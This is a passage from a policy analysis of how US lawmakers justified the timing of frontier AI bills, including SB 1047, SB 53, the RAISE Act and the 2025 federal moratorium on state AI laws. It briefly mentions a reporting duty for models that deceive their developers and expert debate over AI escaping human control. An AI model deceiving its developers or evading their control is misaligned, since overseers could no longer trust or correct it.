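On the tobacco comparison, the group acknowledges the companies' commitments in the final text and replies that only time will tell whether they keep them. That is a fair reply, and it explains why the group wants outside verification. The second complaint seems odd, because the three longest cases ended in worm attacks, cancer and global warming. Perhaps the commenters meant that the cases never show regulation itself going wrong, which would be a good criticism. The group does not answer it directly. It says in general terms that it maintains different views on many of the criticisms, and it lists the state's capacity to regulate among questions for further study.

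The group also revised the report between March and June. It added several paragraphs on new evidence of risk, including the OpenAI and Anthropic reports from April and May, and put more weight on building safety into a technology from the start. It wrote more about how state and federal rules interact, companies' internal use of their own models, and the First Amendment problems that disclosure laws can raise. It strengthened its criticism of laws that depend on training compute alone. The need to add new evidence after three months gives some support to the group's wish to keep rules adaptable.

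### Thresholds that can move

The eighth principle is about how to decide whom a law should cover. The working group compares four kinds of threshold and advises legislators to choose one that fits the law's purpose.

| What the law measures | When a developer knows the answer | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its number of employees | At any time | Generally undesirable, because it can miss a small but influential developer such as China's DeepSeek |
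| The cost of training, such as compute | Roughly, before training starts | Useful as a first filter, but not alone |
| The model's results on risk tests | After training | Promising, but people disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | After release | Promising, but developers of open models may not know who uses them |

The last rows hold the measures closest to actual harm, but by the time a regulator can apply them, it may be too late to require anything about how the developer trained the model. Compute is a crude proxy for risk, but a regulator can apply it early. The group also recommends asking whether outsiders can verify a measure. It cites an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and many ignored the law as a result.

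Compute thresholds also go out of date, because of inference scaling and because developers learn to get the same ability from less training. The group therefore wants lawmakers to be able to update the threshold and, if necessary, replace compute as the measure. It points to the EU AI Act, which lets regulators consider other criteria, including a model's number of users, and lets a scientific panel flag risky models below the compute threshold.

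This advice comes closest to what an early law needs to remain correctable, but the group does not say whether the legislature or an agency should make the changes. In its chapter on incident reporting, the group does suggest letting agencies widen the list of events that companies must report. It cites as a precedent California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information. Both examples concern adding duties, and the group offers no advice on who should have the power to remove a rule that proves pointless. SB 53, which California adopted later in 2025, had to settle who could change its thresholds and how.

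## How have American lawmakers justified frontier AI bills?

American lawmakers were comparing AI with social media two years before California's experts published a report they could quote. On May 16, 2023, Senator Blumenthal opened his subcommittee's first hearing on AI with a recording of software imitating his voice. The software had been trained on his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words after he asked it how he would open the hearing. The script expressed regret about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation." Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Blumenthal called the result impressive and then made much the same point himself.

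He said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment," and that children were now encountering predators and toxic content online. He argued that Congress therefore had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real." He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and courts to hold companies liable for harm.

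In his speech, Blumenthal drew two lessons from social media. He blamed Congress for doing too little, which is a reason to act quickly. But he also named an early law, Section 230, as a past mistake, which suggests lawmakers should be careful about what an early law gives away. He had just listed housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice-cloning fraud as harms that people had already seen, so it was too late to act before some of the harms on his list appeared.

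Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, blamed Congress for taking almost two decades to address child abuse on social media. He said his committee had approved four bills on it the week before, without a dissenting vote. He thought the delay was natural, because the Senate exists to "slow things down." If he was right, Congress will be late to regulate any fast-moving technology, and a senator who wants quick rules will need a faster body to write them.

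Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said that the answer was partly up to Congress. He also noted that nobody could have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet caught the public's attention. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that a period of public focus on AI was "precisely the time" to build guardrails, though she wanted to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited AI's growing capability and suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of ability.

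Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) described the hearing as a call to learn from social media and act soon. Blumenthal repeated and strengthened the comparison through the year. In July he said the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger," in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He did not claim that AI would become harder to control than social media until September, when he used the image of the escaping horse.

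Advocates outside Congress also took up the comparison with social media. Kate Forscey of the Center for AI Policy wrote in *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* (2024) that the opportunity to avoid those mistakes was "slipping through our fingers." She worried less about weapons than about addictive feeds and agreeable chatbots, which might teach people to hand their decisions to machines. That harm would be gradual, as social media's was, so her comparison is closer than most.

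### SB 1047 and the veto

While Congress held hearings, Wiener took SB 1047 through the California legislature. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. A first offense could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

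Wiener justified the bill by pointing to AI's growing capabilities, as he had when he announced a forerunner in 2023. Some opponents, like Dean Ball, thought there would still be time to legislate once the danger was proven. Business groups complained that the bill ignored small developers, who they said could also build risky models.

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener on timing, writing that "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejecting the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's design. Because it covered only the largest models, he argued, it might give the public "a false sense of security," when smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous. He also said that the bill did not consider where people used a model and that its rules were not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

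Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and concluded that its rules must be adaptable. According to the early-window argument, legislators should regulate a technology while it is young, but for Newsom AI's youth meant mainly that nobody knew enough about it yet, which is Collingridge's information problem. His complaint about adaptability was his weakest, since SB 1047 would have let its Board update which models the law covered.

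Newsom vetoed the bill for lack of evidence, then rightly commissioned the expert report to gather some. The group ran no new tests of dangerous models, but it could use what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google newly published about their own models' risks while it worked. The delay therefore produced some learning, though much of it came from companies that could choose whether to publish.

### SB 53 and the evidence dilemma

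Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's advice on transparency. It required large developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill on July 16, 2025. Its staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the fullest official justification of the bill.

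The committee analysis opens with the evidence dilemma. It reports that critics think the evidence is too thin to justify regulation, then quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on the risks of acting early and of waiting. It adds that Newsom's veto had emphasized "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma." Newsom can't have used that term, because the report that coined it appeared four months after his veto. But the committee's reading is fair, because he had agreed that waiting was dangerous and had refused to act on poor evidence.

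The dilemma doesn't favor either side, so the committee needed another reason to legislate, and it found one in the kind of law SB 53 would be. The draft findings, which give the legislature's reasons, say that companies studying their own technology learn far more about it than the public knows, and that disclosure can correct this. They also say there is growing evidence that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. They don't mention social media or claim that AI will become harder to control. Their argument is close to the one Casper and colleagues made for process rules, which is that such rules produce the evidence lawmakers lack.

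To show that AI models were becoming more capable, the committee quoted their developers. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, and that a later version might, within months, cut the cost of a serious attack to a tenth or less. Because Google knew the model best, its forecast is better evidence than a critic's fears.

The committee's other main piece of evidence was weaker. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without special training spent an hour using chatbots, which helped them identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and told them how to obtain and make the viruses. But the California experts had advised lawmakers to ask how much danger models add to what people already face, for instance from search engines. The committee quoted that advice but did not describe a comparison group of students who tried the same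 task with only a search engine.

The committee made its strongest argument for acting early when it defended outside audits. Citing the energy industry's history, it wrote that earlier independent audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis, and that "reactive policies benefit no one except bad actors." The California experts had claimed only that outside assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions. Because few qualified auditors existed, the committee added an audit requirement that would start in 2030, and hoped the requirement itself would create a market for auditors.

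Eight weeks later, the bill no longer required audits. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and dated September 11, lists the concessions lawmakers had made in response to opposition. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it led to death or injury, whereas the July version covered any such theft.

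That last change, which means the state hears about a stolen model only after someone is hurt, conflicts with the reasons given for the bill. Early reporting was meant to give the state time to act, and a theft is a warning that someone may do harm later. Developers must still report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

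Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, backed the final bill. In a letter that the committee quotes, the company said the choice was to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow." It also argued for acting soon because, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back the safety work and disclosures they were already making voluntarily. That argument may still be right, but Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so the law would place little new burden on it and would bind rivals that did less. Anthropic also praised the bill for following the experts' principle of "trust but verify", although lawmakers had by then removed the audits, which were the main means of verifying.

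In a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office said that the risks grew with the models' power and that SB 53 would turn voluntary promises into a common standard. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. In his statements that day, he focused less on catastrophe than he had in his veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while innovation continued. Newsom wrote to the state senators that the law would help California monitor critical safety incidents and respond to them quickly, according to a copy of *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025).

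### The RAISE Act and the "limited time window"

Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. He wrote that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all" (MultiState, *The RAISE Act*, 2025). He asked developers to have a safety plan, let outsiders review it, disclose major incidents and not fire employees who raise concerns. The legislature passed an amended version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul later signed it into law.

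While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, Bores, who was running for Congress, spoke to Tech Brew for *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. He said he didn't want AI to end up like social media, where lawmakers were trying to "graft on policies" up to 20 years late. By his account, California's expert report said that "we have a limited time window where governments can act." After that, nobody would know what world they were in, and practices might be so ingrained that it would be harder to shape AI for everyone's benefit.

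Bores had a basis for his version, since a heading in the report reads that policy windows don't stay open forever, but he left out the experts' doubts about it. He also changed the reason, because the experts' example was the design of the internet and he was talking about company practices. His worry is plausible, but the history of the internet doesn't support it.

*Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), a statement that Bores and the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, issued on July 31, 2025, makes a similar mistake. It accurately quotes the California report that the opportunity "may not remain open indefinitely," but the preceding sentence claims a "growing consensus among experts" that the window may close soon. A single report does not establish a consensus, and an opportunity that may not last forever could still last for decades. The California experts had noted that some people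 who have studied the dangers think they are decades away.

The two sponsors issued the statement because Sam Altman had warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant." They wrote that he was right and that the time to prevent catastrophe was now. Their argument rests on AI's growing capability. If models can soon help someone make a weapon, a rule against releasing such models is worth having this year, even if it would be just as easy to pass next year.

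In an op-ed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argued mostly that competition pushes companies to test their models less. If one company spends six months testing a model and its rival spends three, the rival launches first and wins customers, so the first company cuts its own testing to three months, and then to two. A legal minimum would keep companies from cutting further. He said developers were already shortening their tests.

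His precedent was New York's own cybersecurity law. The state set security rules for financial firms in 2017 and for other businesses that hold New Yorkers' data in 2019, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. This counters the claim that regulation drives companies away, but it weakens his case for regulating early, because banks had relied on computers for decades by 2017 and, by his own account, the rules still worked. He also measured success by the attorney general's settlements and lawsuits, which show that the state enforces the rules but not how many breaches they prevented.

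### A repeat of social media?

When the legislature passed RAISE, Adam Billen of Encode, a group that campaigned for it, said that lawmakers were protecting New Yorkers from AI's harms "rather than waiting until they're already here." According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he also believed the act would prevent a repeat of how policymakers had handled social media.

But RAISE deals with a different kind of harm. The version the legislature passed covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion in damage. Social media's alleged harms came to millions of teenagers gradually, through features that kept them scrolling. The nearest AI equivalent would be a chatbot that encourages a lonely child to depend on it, and a safety plan for bioweapons would not address that. Bores seems to have understood this, because he told Tech Brew that protecting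 children from chatbots would take other bills.

The comparison with social media does hold for disclosure. Outsiders could not see Meta's internal studies for years, and both RAISE and SB 53 require developers to publish some of what they know. But the comparison persuades voters mainly because they remember social media and few of them have heard of compute thresholds.

### Waiting for Congress

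State lawmakers also cited the federal government's failure to act. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress." Anthropic preferred a federal law but told the committee that AI's advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington." Bores wanted Congress to set the standard and the states to act until it did.

Federal inaction is a reason for states to act, but it is a reason to act now only if the danger will arrive before Congress acts. Durbin's description of the Senate and the record on children's online safety make that believable.

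Bores told Tech Brew that he would call RAISE a failure if it were still the only standard in five or ten years. He said lobbyists wrongly assume that states are as static as Washington. In 2023 Congress passed 27 laws and New York passed 774. New York also regularly lets laws expire, renews them or changes them. But many state laws are routine, and these totals don't show that legislators would reopen a contested AI law. The July analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill then let the attorney general update by regulation which developers it covered, and that RAISE included no such power.

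Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. In late 2025, Bores had listed it with Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado as states where legislators were already trying to fill the gap left by Washington. In September 2026, the bill's sponsor joined the state lawmakers' appeal to AI companies to pace development, which treats slow government as a problem even for states that have legislated.

### What the opponents said about timing

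Critics of the bills said that the risks were speculative. The committee partly agreed, describing loss of control and mass harm by malicious users as less established than problems such as bias and fake images. It also said that experts disagreed considerably about whether AI might escape human control. Supporters replied that a law about disclosure needs less proof than a law about what companies may build. That is a good reply for SB 53, but a weaker one for the part of RAISE, as the legislature passed it, that barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

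Opponents also thought legislators were writing definitions too soon. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told New York's leaders that developers can't foresee every harm, and that RAISE required safety protocols "without clear standards" for judging them. In California, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so nobody could tell which warnings the whistleblower rules protected.

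The sponsors responded by letting each company write its own plan and then holding the company to it. This avoids writing immature science into law, but it also lets a careless developer set itself an easy test. Legislators must still define some terms in the statute itself. Between July and September 2025, California's legislators lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counted as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. No discovery about AI that summer explains those changes, and the numbers probably came from bargaining.

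The opponents' third complaint was about small developers, but they disagreed about the problem. The AI Alliance warned that RAISE would hold back open-source development. Legislators in both states had tried to spare small firms, New York by setting a $100 million spending threshold and California by adding the revenue test. The California trade groups then objected that the revenue test exempted small but dangerous developers. They cited China's DeepSeek and the state's experts, who had advised against judging developers by their size.

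A bill can't easily satisfy both. The trade groups wanted rules based on a model's risk, which regulators can't know until someone has tested the model. The draft findings of SB 53 postponed the problem. They said that smaller companies' models may become a significant danger in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." This wording implies that legislators expected to be able to act later and did not believe the window was closing.

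### Which window did they mean?

The speakers feared that delay would lead to different losses. Some never said how control would be lost, so a few entries below are the closest match.

| Speaker | What delay would cost | Kind of window |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal, May 2023 | Harms arrive before the rules do | Harm, though he didn't say it would be permanent |
| Blumenthal, September 2023 | AI escapes control, like a horse from a barn | Unclear: he didn't say what would make control harder |
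| Hawley | AI's character is still open | Design hardens |
| Montgomery, IBM | The public stops paying attention | Political attention passes |
| Forscey | People come to depend on AI | Design hardens, through its users' habits |
| Newsom's veto | A major catastrophe | Irreversible harm |
| SB 53 committee | A sudden leap makes mitigation impossible | Irreversible harm |
| Anthropic | Competition erodes voluntary safety work | Company practice hardens |
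| Bores, memo | Human extinction | Irreversible harm |
| Bores, interview | Practices become ingrained | Company practice hardens |
| Billen, Encode | Harms arrive before the rules do | Harm, though he didn't say it would be permanent |

None of the lawmakers argued that they had to act quickly before the industry grew too powerful to regulate. Gounardes and Bores came close when they accused technology companies and investors of spending heavily to kill the bill. Soon after Bores spoke to Tech Brew, a $100 million political fund backed by investors and AI companies announced that his campaign would be its first target. The two sponsors treated the industry's money as an obstacle to getting the governor to sign the bill, but they would face it again if they tried to strengthen the law.

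Officials most often justified these bills by citing the risk of catastrophe, which supports a stricter law than SB 53, the one California passed. If a released model could help someone kill thousands of people, the state would want to stop the release, as SB 1047 would have done. SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain what they have done about the risk. Concern about company practice is a much better justification for SB 53, because a duty to publish safety plans can keep companies from quietly abandoning them. Anthropic, which had its own safety plans to protect, was the main source of that argument.

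## What did each side say about timing in the 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws?

In the spring of 2025, while legislators in California and New York worked on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. They put this moratorium in the budget bill that President Trump called his "big, beautiful bill." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. Supporters had argued that it was too early for 50 states to write AI rules, while opponents had argued that ten years was too long to go without them.

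### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the moratorium on May 11, and the full House passed it on May 22. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the text. It provides $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI, and bars states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

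The last term, the broadest, covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit score fits that description. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that this definition, which the Senate kept, could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and electricity pricing.

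State legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but nobody could have enforced them until the summer of 2035. The ban would also have covered laws already in force, such as Utah's requirement that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI.

The proposed ban had two main exceptions. The first, which the House added late, would have let states enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that it would protect the enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material. The second would have let states enforce laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, so long as those laws put no special burden on AI. The drafters put their allowance for general laws that treat AI like any comparable technology inside this second exception. Read literally, a consumer protection statute would not qualify, because its main purpose isn't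 to spread AI. Supporters could reply that such a statute doesn't regulate AI in the first place, but the courts would have had to settle the question.

The criminal exception might also have encouraged harsher laws. A state that wanted developers to file safety reports could have kept that requirement by making it a crime not to file, which goes further than California or New York wanted.

Republicans used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills. Waiving the rule also takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

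### The Senate version and the broadband money

On June 5 the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version meant to survive that rule. It replaced the direct ban with a condition that states pause enforcement for ten years to qualify for a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund, which the bill added to BEAD, the federal program for extending broadband. Cruz's committee insisted that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*.

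Cantwell disputed that. In her analysis, the new conditions applied to the whole broadband statute, and so to all $42.45 billion in the program, about 85 times the size of the new fund. States had already received their allocations, but none had yet committed money to the companies that would lay the cables. Utah, for example, might have had to stop enforcing its AI law to release $317 million it was already counting on. Cruz's side said the text reached only the new money. The dispute was over how to read a few cross-references, and neither reading was ever tested, but a state budget director could hardly have ignored the risk.

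In late June Cruz worked out a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who opposed the moratorium. According to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), the compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers, as well as laws against identity theft. Consumer groups said the exemptions were too vague to rely on. One group, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, predicted that technology companies would challenge nearly every state law in court.

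Blackburn withdrew on the evening of June 30. She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The amendment passed early the next morning, during a 27-hour voting session. Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

### The case for a pause

Cruz had made his argument on May 8, three days before the House text appeared, at a hearing with Sam Altman and other technology executives. He called AI "a critical inflection point" and said that the country that led in it would shape the century's global order (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025). He argued that America therefore had to choose now between entrepreneurial freedom and European "command and control."

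Cruz also thought the timing mattered, because the United States could lose its AI lead for good if it chose badly. He feared regulation more than the technology. Altman, who had suggested licensing to the Senate two years earlier, now said requiring companies to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous."

Other supporters of the ban said the states were moving too soon. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* accused them of "(undue) haste" and gave SB 1047 as an example. But Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought its rules lacked an empirical basis, so in that case the state corrected its own haste. Americans for Tax Reform (ATR), a lobby group, counted thousands of state proposals and said nobody could comply with 50 different laws. Proposals are a poor measure of that problem because most are never enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade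 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, were enacted. That is still a lot of law for a small company to follow, even though many of the 131 would not apply to it.

The supporters' best argument was that Congress needed time to learn. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, had proposed a federal "learning period" for AI in 2024. The National Retail Federation said there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI," but asked for a pause on enforcing both those states' existing laws and any new ones. Its statement appears in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, published by Cruz's committee. Congress probably could not have learned much from laws that nobody was enforcing.

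The bill set up no other way to learn about AI's risks or the effects of state laws. None of the $500 million in the House text was for studying them, and the text set no date by which Congress had to act. When Britain put off legislation in 2023, it at least created an institute to test advanced models.

### Was the internet a good model?

Cruz told the May hearing that Washington had deliberately regulated the early internet with a light touch. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a 1998 law that he said created "a 10-year internet tax moratorium" so that state laws would not "balkanize and stymie the promise of e-commerce." He said that by 2000 the country had seen five years of record productivity gains and investment, while Europe regulated heavily and its economy, about the size of America's in 1993, fell far behind.

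Cruz had the length of the tax moratorium wrong. *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, says the 1998 law set a three-year moratorium, from October 1998 to October 2001. Congress then extended it eight times before making it permanent in a trade law.

That history weakens the case for a temporary pause more than the wrong number does. An opponent could fairly say that Cruz's own precedent was a three-year measure that never ended. But each extension needed a vote, and Congress chose eight times not to let the moratorium lapse, perhaps because it thought the policy was working. People who benefit from a tax exemption also have a strong reason to defend it, and AI companies would have had as strong a reason to defend an exemption from state regulation.

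The tax law was also much narrower than the AI proposal. It stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing electronic commerce in discriminatory or overlapping ways. It did not stop them from regulating internet companies, and states that already taxed access could continue until June 2020. A comparable AI law would have barred special state taxes on chatbots but left states free to regulate AI companies.

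Congress did regulate the internet in the 1990s. In 1998, it limited one state power but also created a federal protection by passing COPPA, the children's privacy law. The AI moratorium included no comparable protection. The Telecommunications Act, Cruz's other example, contained Section 230, the immunity that has proved hard to revise. IAPP also noted that, unlike the internet of the 1990s, AI would get a "regulatory sandbox" under Cruz's plan, which lets companies try out products with some rules relaxed.

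Cruz's economic evidence is just as weak. He credited the American lead over Europe to technology and shale oil, but internet policy had nothing to do with shale. Europe's early privacy law fits his account, but Europe also had a milder version of Section 230, which does not. Light regulation may well have helped American companies grow, but his comparison doesn't show that they needed protection from state law to do so.

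### The case against ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a New York Times op-ed on June 5, 2025, that a ten-year ban was far too long because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. He understood the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but warned that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state rules nor national ones. He wanted Congress to require developers to publish how they test their models.

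Both sides can use the pace of AI as an argument, though. The moratorium's supporters said roughly that a state law written today may be useless in two years if the technology is unrecognizable by then. But a state can amend an outdated law, whereas under the moratorium it could only have waited.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, told Privacy Daily (2025) that because there was no federal AI law, it was "extremely wrong to preemptively tie states' hands for 10 years." Blackburn made the same argument about social media when she left the compromise, saying Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy law. Congress had not passed either by the November 2026 elections, so by Blackburn's standard a moratorium would still be premature.

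State officials made up most of the opposition. Legislators of both parties from all 50 states wrote to Congress in June. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents.

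Many of these people believed that states should try different rules so that others could see which ones worked. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, later called the states "laboratories of democracy" during a debate.

Letting states try different rules works better for some AI laws than for others. If Texas and Ohio regulate AI in hospitals differently, researchers can compare the hospitals. But a company that trains a frontier model usually sells the same model in every state, so it may well follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Researchers would then have no unregulated state to use for comparison, and people in other states would be affected by rules they had no vote on. ATR had a point when it called AI "plainly interstate commerce."

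Still, Congress has learned from the states how to write a rule for frontier AI developers. In June 2026 two House members published a draft federal law that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Those terms are close to those in California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed eight months earlier. The drafters borrowed California's wording before anyone could know whether the law worked.

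### Who could have undone a moratorium?

Both sides said they were keeping options open. Supporters of the ban wanted Congress to be able to design one national policy before 50 state policies were in place, and opponents wanted states to be able to respond to whatever happened. The fairest way to compare the two claims is to suppose each side turned out to be wrong.

If a state passes a bad AI law, its legislature can repeal it at the next session, and Congress can override it at any time. If the moratorium had become law and proved to be a mistake, only Congress could have corrected it. The House passed the moratorium in a bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, and the final budget bill passed there 51 to 50. Repealing the moratorium would ordinarily have taken 60 Senate votes. Opponents could perhaps have repealed it with a simple majority in another budget bill, but the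 Byrd Rule would have applied to that bill too.

The Senate version was a little easier for states to avoid, because a state could have turned down the money attached to it. On Cruz's reading, that state would have given up a share of $500 million. On Cantwell's, it would have lost its whole broadband allocation.

The moratorium had one advantage over most state laws: unless Congress acted, it would have expired in 2035 and the states would have regained their powers. Many early laws stay on the books because nobody revisits them, so an expiry date is useful. But ten years is a long time to wait, and the internet tax moratorium shows that Congress can keep renewing a temporary measure.

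Some evidence would have been lost by the time the ban ended. The House text listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI, which would have covered the rules that Casper and colleagues want early because they produce evidence, such as duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Nobody could have enforced SB 53's reporting duties before July 2035 unless the state attached a criminal penalty. A regulator that started collecting reports in 2035 could not have recovered the ones companies never wrote in 2027.

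The moratorium would have made it easier for Congress to impose a single set of rules later, because companies would not have built their businesses around 50 different ones. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a Washington policy group, said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Jung was talking about entrenched law, and he is probably right, since every state that passes an AI law gains officials who enforce it and voters who expect it to last. But the moratorium would also have meant ten years without state rules, and Congress had given little sign that it would use the time.

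### Why did the Senate vote 99–1?

The vote is weaker evidence of senators' opinions than it looks. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote against striking the provision, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Even Cruz supported the amendment to strike it in the end, and he admitted that many of his colleagues would have preferred not to vote. Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, the moratorium was lost, and few Republicans wanted to go on record for it. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have passed "easily" if she had stayed. Nobody can check that, and the final count is little evidence of how much support a milder version had.

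Blackburn's reasons matter most because her change of mind ended the deal. She said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." She also feared it would threaten Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which was passed to protect musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She had already accepted a five-year pause, and her final objection was to the wording of the exceptions.

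Other Republicans also talked mostly about particular laws and money. Axios (2025) reported that they valued their states' AI rules and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to strike the provision. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called the result a win for Republican governors. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she was "almost 100% of the time in favor of states' rights" but was inclined to back the moratorium if Cruz was right that it would spare laws like Tennessee's.

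Blackburn and Greene both argued that Congress should not take power from the states before it had a federal law to put in place of theirs. That view doesn't depend on how fast AI is moving. Amodei's argument, that a decade is too long because the technology changes so quickly, is harder to find in the Republican senators' statements. Even without it, they would probably still have opposed a five-year pause that left Tennessee's musicians unprotected.

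### The executive order

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with a plan for light regulation that included his sandbox. Roll Call (2025) reported that at a hearing that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the varying state laws "anti-innovation," but that Cruz did not describe the federal standard that would replace them. Michael Baumgartner, a House Republican, introduced a bill for another "temporary moratorium." *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that House leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill in November. None of these efforts produced a law.

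On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money that does not go into building networks. Five months earlier, the Senate had rejected using broadband funds as leverage against state AI laws.

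Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right that an order, unlike a statute, cannot override them. It can only direct officials to sue and to withhold money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws by implication. EPIC disputed that as well, and by the end of November no court had ruled on the theory.

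A future president could cancel the order in a day, so it is far easier to reverse than the moratorium would have been. But the order may have influenced states even without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill and called the bill unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it then died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending, though its legislators may have had their own reasons. Utah's voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's stand, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

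### The bills of 2026

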